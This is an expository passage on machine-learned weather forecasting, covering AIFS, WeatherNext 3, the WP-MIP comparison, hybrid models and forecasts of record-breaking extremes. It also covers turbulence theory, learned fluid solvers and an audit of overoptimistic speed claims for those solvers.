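ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that its single forecast is more accurate than that of ECMWF's physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and lead times. ECMWF also has an ensemble version, trained on a score based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that this version outperforms the 9 km physics-based ensemble for most variables without smoothing its forecasts. ECMWF upgraded the ensemble version in May 2026.

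Google's WeatherNext 3, from September 2026, produces a new 64-member ensemble of 15-day forecasts every hour. Its inputs are two recent analyses (estimates of the state of the atmosphere) from ECMWF and the latest 12 hourly images from weather satellites (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). It predicts hourly surface weather on a 0.1-degree grid (about 11 km), which is as fine as that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It predicts most upper-air variables on a coarser 0.25-degree grid.

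In tests on data from 2024, WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% for upper-air variables several days ahead. This makes its forecasts about as good as WeatherNext 2's were six hours closer to the event. At the historical rate of one day per decade, that gain would have taken two and a half years, but Google achieved it in little more than one. At weather stations that the network had not seen in training, its short-range temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 40% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For rain, the CRPS was up to 60% lower when forecasts were checked against a satellite-based estimate, but only about 10% lower when they were checked against rain gauges. The gauges are the fairer test because the network had trained on the satellite estimate.

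Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with ECMWF's upgraded AI ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast, though the sample is small and covers only one season. Its individual forecasts still show mesh patterns, especially in rain, and its station temperature forecasts can jump every six hours, when the network draws new random numbers.

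National weather services have developed their own models. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares AI, physics-based and hybrid models from 11 institutions in a project supported by the World Meteorological Organization. The American agency NOAA contributed an AI model based on GraphCast's design, trained on ERA5 and then adjusted using analyses from ECMWF and NOAA. Canada and Japan contributed models with the same basic design.

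The project collected 122 ten-day forecasts from each model, starting every three days through 2024. In one set, each centre used its own estimate of the starting state, called an analysis, and in another they all used ECMWF's. Among the physics-based models started from their own centres' analyses, ECMWF's was the most accurate for temperature at 500 hPa. The GraphCast-based models had errors similar to that model's, even when they started from other centres' analyses, and ECMWF's AI model had smaller errors than any of these.

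All the AI models in the comparison also lost too much energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km, and how much they lost depended on their training. Germany's model, trained only on single three-hour steps, kept the most detail, but its errors grew faster. China's model, whose training included forecasts out to ten days, had the lowest temperature errors after day seven but lost energy even in patterns 8,000 km across. Its forecasts resembled an ensemble average. The project compared only single forecasts from models trained largely on squared error, so this result does not apply to ensembles trained on the CRPS.

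McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues conclude that current AI models cannot simply replace physics-based ones, because they predict only some of the variables that weather services need. The AI models also underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones.

### What still comes from simulation

Most of these networks depend on a physics-based model for their training data. Where a reanalysis has no observations, its model fills in values using relationships such as the one between wind and pressure. The networks learn these relationships implicitly, as *Learning from nature* (2025) explains. A network trained on ERA5 can still forecast better than the model used to produce it, because observations repeatedly correct ERA5 towards the real weather. The network therefore learns mainly how the atmosphere changed, rather than how the model would have drifted over ten days.

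The networks can still learn errors from the reanalysis where observations correct it poorly. Rain is a known weakness of ERA5, and Lam, Price and their colleagues left it out of their main scores. WeatherNext 3 reduces the problem by also training on satellite rain estimates and weather station readings. But when its developers first added the stations, its temperature forecasts became badly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed this by adding imaginary stations with values taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses.

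The starting state usually comes from simulation too. GraphCast, AIFS and WeatherNext all start from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and ECMWF uses its physics-based model to produce one. This takes time. Rasp and colleagues estimate that the latest global analysis available is always between 6 and 12 hours old, so they added hourly satellite images as input.

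### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF is also developing AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), a system that uses no analysis or reanalysis. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, describes a version called GraphDOP. It takes 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments and encodes each reading at the nearest point of an internal mesh. The network then predicts what the instruments will record over the next 12 hours, and training compares these predictions with the actual readings. It can also predict what a thermometer would show at a place that has none.

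Boucher and colleagues compared June 2022 forecasts from GraphDOP and ECMWF's physics-based model against instrument readings. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's temperature error near the ground began at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model at the same resolution, and the errors were about equal by day four. GraphDOP's surface wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two models had similar errors for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physics-based model was more accurate.

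These results are promising, but they cover only one summer month, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter. The comparison also used coarser grids than ECMWF's operational model. Some of the advantage at the surface may come from training on the same kinds of instrument readings that the test used. A physics-based model predicts an average for a whole grid cell, which can differ from the temperature at one thermometer.

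By November 2026, ECMWF was running a prototype in real time. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the prototype processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. Two versions run every day, on grids of about 100 km and 30 km. Because the system runs in real time, it has to handle late, missing and faulty readings. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) adds that relying on observations alone would make forecasts more vulnerable to instrument failures and calibration changes.

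### Hybrid models

A *hybrid model* combines an equation solver with learned components. In Google's NeuralGCM, a conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of air, using the kind of equations that weather services returned to in 1966. A neural network replaces the parameterisations. For each vertical column of air, the same network takes conditions such as temperature, humidity and sunlight, and estimates how clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes will change them.

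Earlier hybrids often became unstable because researchers trained the learned part separately and then inserted it into a model. A small error could push the winds into a state the network had never seen, where it made larger errors. Kochkov and colleagues instead trained NeuralGCM's network while it ran with the solver. They compared forecasts of up to five days with ERA5 and traced the error back through hundreds of steps to adjust the network. This required a solver written so that a computer can calculate how each output depends on earlier values.

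NeuralGCM's ensemble, on a grid of about 140 km, had lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for almost all variables and lead times in 2020. It also kept a more realistic balance between wind and pressure than GraphCast. In another test, Kochkov and colleagues trained both models on data up to 2017 and ran them on the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the weather got further from its training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. Because NeuralGCM's solver handles the movement of air, researchers can separate the moisture that winds bring into a column of air from the moisture the network adds or removes. They can't see why the network adds or removes it. The model also underestimates extreme rain in the tropics.

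Weather services have mostly taken a different approach, in which an AI forecast guides a complete physics-based model. The three hybrids in WP-MIP, from ECMWF, Canada and the UK, all use this method, called *spectral nudging*. The physics-based model runs as usual, but at each step the program pulls its largest weather patterns, those longer than 2,000 or 2,500 km, towards the AI forecast:

rate of change = physics + (AI value − model value) / τ

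The relaxation time τ is 6 or 12 hours. If τ is 12 hours, nudging alone would close about 63% of a gap in that time. Nudging does not act directly on smaller patterns, so the equations can still produce sharp fronts and heavy showers that fit the larger pattern.

The Canadian and British hybrids matched the accuracy of ECMWF's physics-based model for temperature at 500 hPa. Their errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the AI forecasts that guided them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the hybrids' extra small-scale detail, which squared error penalises when it is slightly out of place. The hybrids can also inherit faults from the AI models that guide them. Canada's hybrid drifted towards colder temperatures during the forecast, as its AI model did.

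## Forecasting weather without precedent

Most of the scores on which trained networks beat physics-based models are averages over ordinary weather. Every year, though, some places are hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the decades of data used for training. The equations of motion still hold in record-breaking weather, so a physics-based model has no special reason to fail there. The training data constrain a network only up to the record, just as the late snapshots of the cooling rod did not determine how rough profiles would behave. A network that forecasts record-breaking weather accurately has probably learned something that holds outside its data.

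*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment from 2019, in which Scher and Messori trained a neural network on Lorenz's three-equation chaos model. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when its training data covered every region the system visits. When they left a region out, it did very badly there.

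### Records in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three networks that also produce a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and with operational versions of the first two. They defined records separately for each land cell of the ERA5 grid and each calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. A mild January day therefore counts as a heat record if it was warmer than any January day in that cell during those years.

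The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record counts one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many of them.

Most of the networks had smaller errors than HRES over all weather, but on the records HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The networks forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

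### How selecting records affects the score

Suppose the best possible three-day forecast for some place is a bell curve of temperatures with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The single temperature with the smallest expected squared error is 38 °C. The local record is 41 °C, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a new record is about 6.7%.

When the record is broken, the temperature averages 38 + 2 × 0.1295/0.0668, or about 41.9 °C, so the forecast looks 3.9 degrees too cold. (The 0.1295 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.5.) In all other cases the forecast is about 0.3 degrees too warm on average, and across all occasions the errors cancel. Anyone who checks only the record-breaking cases will therefore see a large cold bias, even though nobody could improve the forecast.

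| Cases selected | Chance | Average temperature | Apparent error of the perfect mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 41 °C (the record) | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | 3.9 degrees too cold |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 degrees too cold |
| Above 43 °C | 0.6% | 43.6 °C | 5.6 degrees too cold |

The error grows almost linearly here too, although the forecast has no cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that any ideal mean forecast has this kind of bias, and that the bias cannot shrink as the threshold rises. The networks in the 2020 test had been trained to predict something close to an average, so the growing error is only weak evidence that they cannot extrapolate.

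Selection does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 38 °C when the record was broken, so it would be just as cold, and its own scatter would raise its typical error from 4.0 to 4.4 degrees. To do better, HRES must have contained extra information about the records, been biased towards extremes, or had an easier reference.

HRES forecast heat records in 2022 about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang was also first author of the original test. HRES missed 47% of the heat records that occurred, while three networks missed between 70% and 82%. But 65% of the heat records HRES forecast did not happen, against 29% to 50% for the networks. A score computed only on observed records ignores these false alarms.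 On a score that counts them, the networks generally did better at longer lead times, though that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues also estimated how much information each forecast would contain after statistical recalibration, and found little difference between the models.

Overforecasting cannot be the whole explanation, because HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records.

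### The choice of reference data

Zhang and colleagues scored most of the networks against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which supplies its initial conditions. This is common practice, since each model reproduces the quirks of its own data. But the two references often disagree about where records occurred. On the coarser grid that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the operational analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 records appeared in both.

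Van Velthoven and colleagues then kept ERA5's list of records fixed and changed only the data used to measure the errors. These are the typical errors two days ahead:

| Records in 2020 | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against ECMWF's analysis | GraphCast, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (degrees) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (degrees) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
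| Wind (metres per second) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Pangu-Weather and FuXi show the same pattern. For temperature, the comparison favors whichever model is scored against its own kind of data. Zhang and colleagues had checked their result by scoring HRES and the operational networks against ECMWF's analysis, but that is the reference on which HRES does best. Their finding is better supported for wind, where HRES had smaller errors on observed records under both references.

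### Ensembles and record heat

An ensemble forecasts a range of outcomes, so it only needs to give a record the right probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, using forecasts for 2022 from half a day to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

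For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead predicted too low a temperature. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast's, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Much of this gap comes from a known fault in the physics-based ensemble, whose members are too similar in their surface temperatures. Wessel and colleagues corrected this with a simple statistical formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, which reduced the ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%. But the corrected ensemble gave records too high a probability, and it still did worse than WeatherNext 2 on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, the correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%, while WeatherNext 2's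 score was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

These figures use ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and both AI models had been adjusted to it in training. Results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Weather stations are a fairer test because neither AI model trained on them directly. At 5,778 stations, 62% to 63% of heat records exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50% to 52% for the AI models. The AI models' advantage is smaller at the stations, but it is the best evidence that they can forecast heat beyond the local record.

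### Cold, wind and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles in the same year, on heat, cold and wind, from two to ten days ahead. They scored the forecasts with a version of the CRPS that integrates only over values beyond the record. This score also penalizes false alarms, in which a forecast gives a record some chance and none occurs.

All four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble at two days when scored against ERA5, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, their leads had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the four were 16–19% better than ECMWF's, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

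They then moved the threshold further beyond the records, measuring the distance in units of how much a month's extreme normally varies from year to year. At two units beyond the heat record, the AI advantage in two-day forecasts rose to between 55% and 62%. This is less impressive than it looks, because only 28 cases in the whole year went that far and most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had given such heat about eight times the probability it should have. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse on the ordinary CRPS. Part of the growing advantage may also reflect a mismatch between ERA5, which defined the records, and the climate of ECMWF's newer model. Wessel and colleagues, using ECMWF's analysis and a finer grid, found that the same ensemble gave heat records too little probability.

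The cold results are more convincing because they include better forecasts of extremes that did occur. In 203 cases two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's score at two days was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (lower is better). For wind, the advantage shrank as the margin beyond the record and the lead time increased. At ten days and two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another network, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, although a third, ArchesWeatherGen, was still better.

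### The Dubai rain of April 2024

Weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another, and a global network's training data covers both places. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In the ERA5 reanalysis, the 12-hour total averaged over a box 100 km wide peaked at 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for the same box between 1979 and 2021.

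Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. GraphCast's forecasts were not capped at the local maximum. FuXi got the timing right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly well.

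Sun and colleagues think GraphCast succeeded by applying what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which they call *translocation*. The southerly wind and the humidity over Dubai were each within their local range, but together they carried more moisture north than ever before in the local data. Many storms of the same type had brought as much moisture and rain to other parts of the northern hemisphere. GraphCast's design should help, because it applies whatever it learns from one region to every other region.

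Sun and colleagues traced GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai back to its inputs and found that it depended slightly on conditions as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific. This is compatible with GraphCast having learned from distant storms but doesn't prove it. A proper test would be to retrain GraphCast without those storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive. They also found that GraphCast poorly forecast five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type in the hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. Its success in Dubai may therefore not extend to storms that are extreme by global standards.

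### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining experiment for tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using a smaller network, FourCastNet. They removed every training state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which took out nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with the same number of states removed at random but the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa.

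The two comparison versions forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong cyclones, the storms began to intensify but stopped at around 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in training, this version predicted that it would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather and the cyclones' paths as well as the others did, so standard scores would not have revealed the problem.

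The reduced training set still contained many deep lows outside the tropics, but they did not help the network forecast Category 5 storms. These lows draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air rather than from condensing moisture, and their winds are arranged differently. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the network learned enough from those in other oceans to forecast some Category 5 storms in the affected basin, though usually less well than the version trained on everything.

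They also checked a physical law that holds approximately above the lowest layer of a cyclone:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull of the pressure field, where g is gravity and Z is the height of a pressure surface at distance r from the centre. The right side gives the centrifugal and Coriolis effects of a wind V circling the centre, where f represents the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this equation. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, even when its training data included strong storms. The model could therefore forecast a deep cyclone without having learned the balance of forces that maintains it.

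This result comes from one older network and one type of storm. By contrast, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that *StormGen*, a network that produces artificial rainstorms, still generated many storms in the most extreme range after its developers had withheld that range from training. Generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than forecasting when a real one will form, because the date and place don't have to be right.

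### Storm intensity and a changed climate

Newer networks are much better at predicting where cyclones go than how strong they become. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The network behind WeatherNext 2 forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 on which the two could be compared. But the peak winds it predicted were too weak in the first days of the forecast, and the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the reference.

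The training data may be part of the cause, since ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. The networks' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's sharper analyses. But after Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for the overall differences in wind and pressure, the relationship between the two matched that in the analyses. The networks seem to have learned how a strong cyclone differs from a weak one better than they learned how intense cyclones get.

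Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and concluded that physics-based models still lead on peak intensity and record-breaking events. Only a handful of those papers dealt with record-breaking events, and almost all of that handful tested networks that give a single forecast. The review did not include the October 2026 ensemble studies, which came too late or were still preprints. Those studies cover a single year, and ECMWF has since refined the grid of its physics-based ensemble.

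A changed climate would be a harder test than any of these. During a record heatwave in 2022, conditions were unusual in one region, but weather elsewhere looked much like the training data. In a much warmer world, temperature and humidity would shift almost everywhere, and the training data might contain no similar weather from any region. Sun and colleagues cite one study in which AI models still made fairly good short-range forecasts under climate change. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulations of other climates to the training data, an approach that Messori and colleagues describe as largely untested. A network trained this way would learn about unprecedented weather from a physics-based model, including any mistakes in how that model represents clouds and rain.

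## Turbulence: full simulation, closures and learned solvers

Weather models have to approximate clouds, soil and radiation because nobody has rules for them that are both exact and practical to compute. For a turbulent stream of plain water, physicists have had the full equations since the 1840s, and they fit on one line. But these equations describe eddies of far more sizes than a computer can simulate.

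### The equations and the cost of solving them

For a fluid of constant density ρ, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p/ρ + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves along. The right side adds up the effects of pressure differences, friction with neighbouring fluid moving at a different speed, and the outside force. The second equation requires as much fluid to leave any small region as enters it.

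The term (u·∇)u causes most of the difficulty because it multiplies the velocity by its own gradient. It lets large eddies break up into smaller ones, while viscosity smooths the small ones away. The *Reynolds number*, Re = UL/ν, compares these two effects for a flow with typical speed U and size L. It is the time viscosity would take to smooth out an eddy of size L, divided by the time the fluid takes to cross it. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of a few thousand. For a car 4 metres long at 30 metres per second, the Reynolds number is about 8 million.

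A full simulation of such a flow needs a grid fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies. Large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a rate of about ε = U³/L per kilogram, and viscosity turns it into heat in the smallest. The size of these is about η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), the only length that can be formed from ε and the viscosity ν, so L/η is about Re^(3/4). The grid needs roughly that many points in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in all.

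At Re = 10,000 this gives 1,000 points in each direction and a billion in total. At Re = 10 million it gives about 178,000 in each direction and 5.6 million billion in total, and storing the velocity and pressure at all of them for a single moment takes about 180 million gigabytes. If the largest eddies in that flow are a metre across, the smallest are about 6 micrometres. Finer grids also need shorter time steps, so the total work grows roughly as Re³. Researchers do run such calculations, called direct numerical simulations, but mostly at modest Reynolds numbers and in simple shapes.

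### Kolmogorov's theory

In 1941 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found a way to describe these eddies statistically without computing any of them. He assumed that as energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones, the statistics of the small ones stop depending on how the flow was stirred and become the same in every direction. He also assumed that for eddies much smaller than those created by stirring, but much larger than those damped by friction, the statistics at a given size depend only on ε, the rate at which energy passes to smaller eddies.

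The rest follows from units. Let E(k) be the energy per unit of wavenumber k (the inverse of eddy size). It has units of m³/s², while ε has units of m²/s³ and k of 1/m. If E depends only on ε and k, it must have the form

E(k) = C ε^a k^b

Matching the seconds gives 3a = 2, so a = 2/3. Matching the metres gives 2a − b = 3, so b = −5/3. This is the −5/3 law that Lorenz's argument about the limits of forecasting relied on. The constant C has to come from measurement and is about 1.5.

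The law has held up very well. Measurements in a tidal channel in British Columbia, published in 1962, matched it over a more than hundredfold range of eddy sizes, and measurements in wind tunnels, jets and the lower atmosphere give much the same slope. The law rests on few assumptions, but it doesn't predict where the next eddy will appear or how much drag a car has.

Kolmogorov's theory also underestimates how often extreme jumps in velocity occur at small scales, an excess that researchers call *intermittency*. By the same reasoning, the difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart should be about (εr)^(1/3), so the average of its sixth power should shrink as r². Experiments give roughly r^1.78. If r falls by a factor of a thousand, the sixth power is on average nearly five times as large as the theory predicts.

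The likely reason, which the physicist Lev Landau pointed out early on, is that the theory uses one average value of ε, while real dissipation is patchy. If dissipation is 10 in a tenth of the fluid and zero elsewhere, its average is 1 but the average of its square is 10, and the sixth power of a velocity difference depends on that square. Later theories correct the exponents by describing how patchy the dissipation is. Nobody has derived the measured exponents from the Navier–Stokes equations.

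### Averaging and the missing stress

An engineer who wants the drag on a car needs the average flow, and cares about the eddies only because they affect it. Let ⟨u⟩ be the average velocity and u′ the departure from it. Averaging the equations gives

∂⟨u⟩/∂t + (⟨u⟩·∇)⟨u⟩ = −∇⟨p⟩/ρ + ν∇²⟨u⟩ + ⟨f⟩ − ∇·⟨u′u′⟩

This matches the original apart from the last term, which appears because the fluctuations average to zero but their products do not. Near a wall, for instance, slow fluid tends to drift away from the wall and fast fluid towards it, and both movements carry momentum towards the wall. The term ⟨u′u′⟩, called the *Reynolds stress*, contains six different averages that cannot be calculated from the equations. One can derive new equations for these six, but they contain averages of products of three fluctuations, and the equations for those contain averages of products of four. At some point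 the modeller has to stop deriving equations and supply a closure. The same problem arises well outside fluid dynamics.

A Reynolds-averaged model, which represents every eddy by a formula, needs less computation than the other usual approach. Most such models treat the eddies as extra viscosity. In the widely used k–ε model, this viscosity is 0.09k²/ε, where k is the energy of the fluctuations and ε is the rate at which they lose it. Two further equations track k and ε. If k is 0.5 m²/s² and ε is 1 m²/s³, the added viscosity is 0.0225 m²/s, about 1,500 times the viscosity of air.

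The 0.09 and the other constants come from simple flows, such as the layer of air along a flat plate. The model works well on similar flows, but it often fails where the air separates from a surface, as behind a car, and in strongly curved or swirling flows. Choosing better constants does not always help, because the form of the closure is also wrong. For example, turbulence in a straight square duct drives weak vortices into the corners, but a model that treats eddies as ordinary friction predicts no such vortices, whatever its constants.

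*Large-eddy simulation* keeps the large eddies and replaces only those smaller than the grid. The large ones depend on the shape of the car or the building, so a general formula for them is unlikely to work. If Kolmogorov was right, the small ones are much the same everywhere. In 1963 the American meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky, who was building a model of the atmosphere's circulation, proposed an added viscosity of

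ν_t = (C_s Δ)² |S|

where Δ is the grid spacing and |S| measures how fast the resolved flow is being sheared. Halving the spacing cuts this viscosity to a quarter if the shear stays the same, since there are then fewer missing eddies to represent.

Douglas Lilly later derived C_s from the −5/3 law, so a compact theory supplies a number that the simulation needs. The added friction has to drain energy from the resolved flow at the rate ε, which requires C_s = (1/π)(2/(3C))^(3/4), or about 0.17 for C = 1.5.

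In practice 0.17 is too high for flow in a channel, where modellers use about 0.1 and reduce it further near the walls. Smagorinsky's formula also adds friction wherever there is shear, even if the flow is smooth. It can only remove energy, although small eddies sometimes pass energy back to larger ones. A later method partly solves the problem of choosing the constant by estimating it during the simulation from the smallest eddies the grid can resolve.

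Walls remain the main weakness of large-eddy simulation. The important eddies shrink near a surface, so close to a wing there are hardly any large ones to simulate. The number of grid points needed to resolve them grows nearly as fast as Re². Engineers often use a Reynolds-averaged formula in the layer next to the wall instead, which brings back that formula's faults.

### Four ways to use learning

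Machine learning has entered this field at several points, and the methods have little in common beyond the fitting.

*Learned closures* change the least, keeping the solver and using a network trained on direct simulations to supply the missing stress. In 2016 Julia Ling and colleagues built such a network so that rotating the flow rotates the predicted stress in the same way, as it must for a real stress. It predicted the corner vortices that the usual model misses. But as with the early weather hybrids, a network that closely reproduces stored stresses can still fail when it runs inside a solver.

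A *neural operator* replaces the solver with a learned map from one whole field to another, such as from the flow now to the flow a second later. The best-known design, the Fourier neural operator, has several layers. Each layer splits its input into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer ones by learned weights, discards the shorter ones and recombines the result. It then adds a simple transformation of the input, applied separately at each point, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Because the learned weights apply to wavelengths rather than grid points, the operator can run on a finer grid than the one it trained on, but it has not necessarily learned what happens at the finer scales.

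In a *physics-informed neural network* (PINN), the network itself is the solution. It takes a position and a time as inputs and outputs the velocity there. Training does not need any recorded flow. The program differentiates the network, substitutes the result into the equations at many points, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the *residual*, the amount by which the equations fail to balance. Each new starting condition normally needs its own training run.

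Equation discovery aims for a compact theory. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, starts from measurements of a few variables and their rates of change. The user supplies a library of possible terms, such as x, xy and z². A regression finds the combination that best matches the rates of change, then the program deletes terms with small coefficients and refits the rest. With three variables and products of up to three of them, each equation has 20 possible terms, or 60 coefficients in all. Only seven of these are nonzero in Lorenz's 1963 chaos model, and SINDy can recover them from data.

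Brunton and colleagues also recovered a three-variable model of the flow past a cylinder, a kind of flow for which three equations are known to be enough. But they had first reduced the flow to a few suitable variables. SINDy needs the right variables and a library that contains the right terms, and computing rates of change from noisy measurements amplifies the noise. A model with so few variables may not exist for a fully turbulent flow, at least not for its detailed motion.

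### An audit of the speed claims

Many papers report that neural networks solve fluid equations hundreds or thousands of times faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the two on a fluid-related equation. Of the 82 they found, 76 reported that the network did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or mixed.

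They then checked whether each of the 76 articles compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the conventional method was an efficient one for that equation. The first condition matters because a network is usually less accurate than the solver whose output it was trained on. The solver could also run faster at lower accuracy by using a coarser grid, so comparing the network with the more accurate solver can exaggerate the network's speed advantage. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) failed at least one condition, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

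McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a better conventional method. In nine, the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the network. Four of the ten show how much the results could change:

| Learned method | Original result | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
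| Fluid solver with learned components, two-dimensional flow | 40–80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned formulas for derivatives, one-dimensional flow | Grid 4–8 times coarser | Grid 2–4 times coarser |
| Learned solver for the pressure equation | 2–3 times faster | About 1,000 times slower |

In the first case, the original comparison used a solver on a 64 by 64 grid, while McGreivy and Hakim used a different method on a 7 by 7 grid. The second solver came from a team led by Dmitrii Kochkov, who later led the work on NeuralGCM.

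Researchers also seem to underreport unfavourable results. In a random sample of articles on the subject, 232 abstracts mentioned a positive or negative result. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim then looked at 60 articles that used PINNs on fluid equations, where researchers generally know that the networks are slower than conventional solvers. Only 8% of these abstracts compared speeds, against 80% for the 76 articles that claimed learning outperformed conventional solvers.

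The verdicts on individual articles depend on the judgement of two specialists, whose search ended in April 2023. They left out weather, Reynolds-averaged models and large-eddy simulation, so the audit provides little evidence about learned closures and doesn't undermine the weather results. In the fluid articles, the equation is known exactly and a solver can get as close to the true answer as computing power allows, so a network can mainly offer speed. A weather network competes with a physical model that only approximates clouds, and forecasters score both on accuracy.

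*The Physics Is the Network* (Todorovic, Gianchandani and Ravela, October 2026) avoids one of the old faults by including a conventional solver that runs on the same kind of chip as the networks. It compares ordinary solvers, three trained networks and PolyNet on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes solitary waves that keep their shape as they travel. PolyNet is a solver written as a network. Its weights are the equation's coefficients, so it needs no training.

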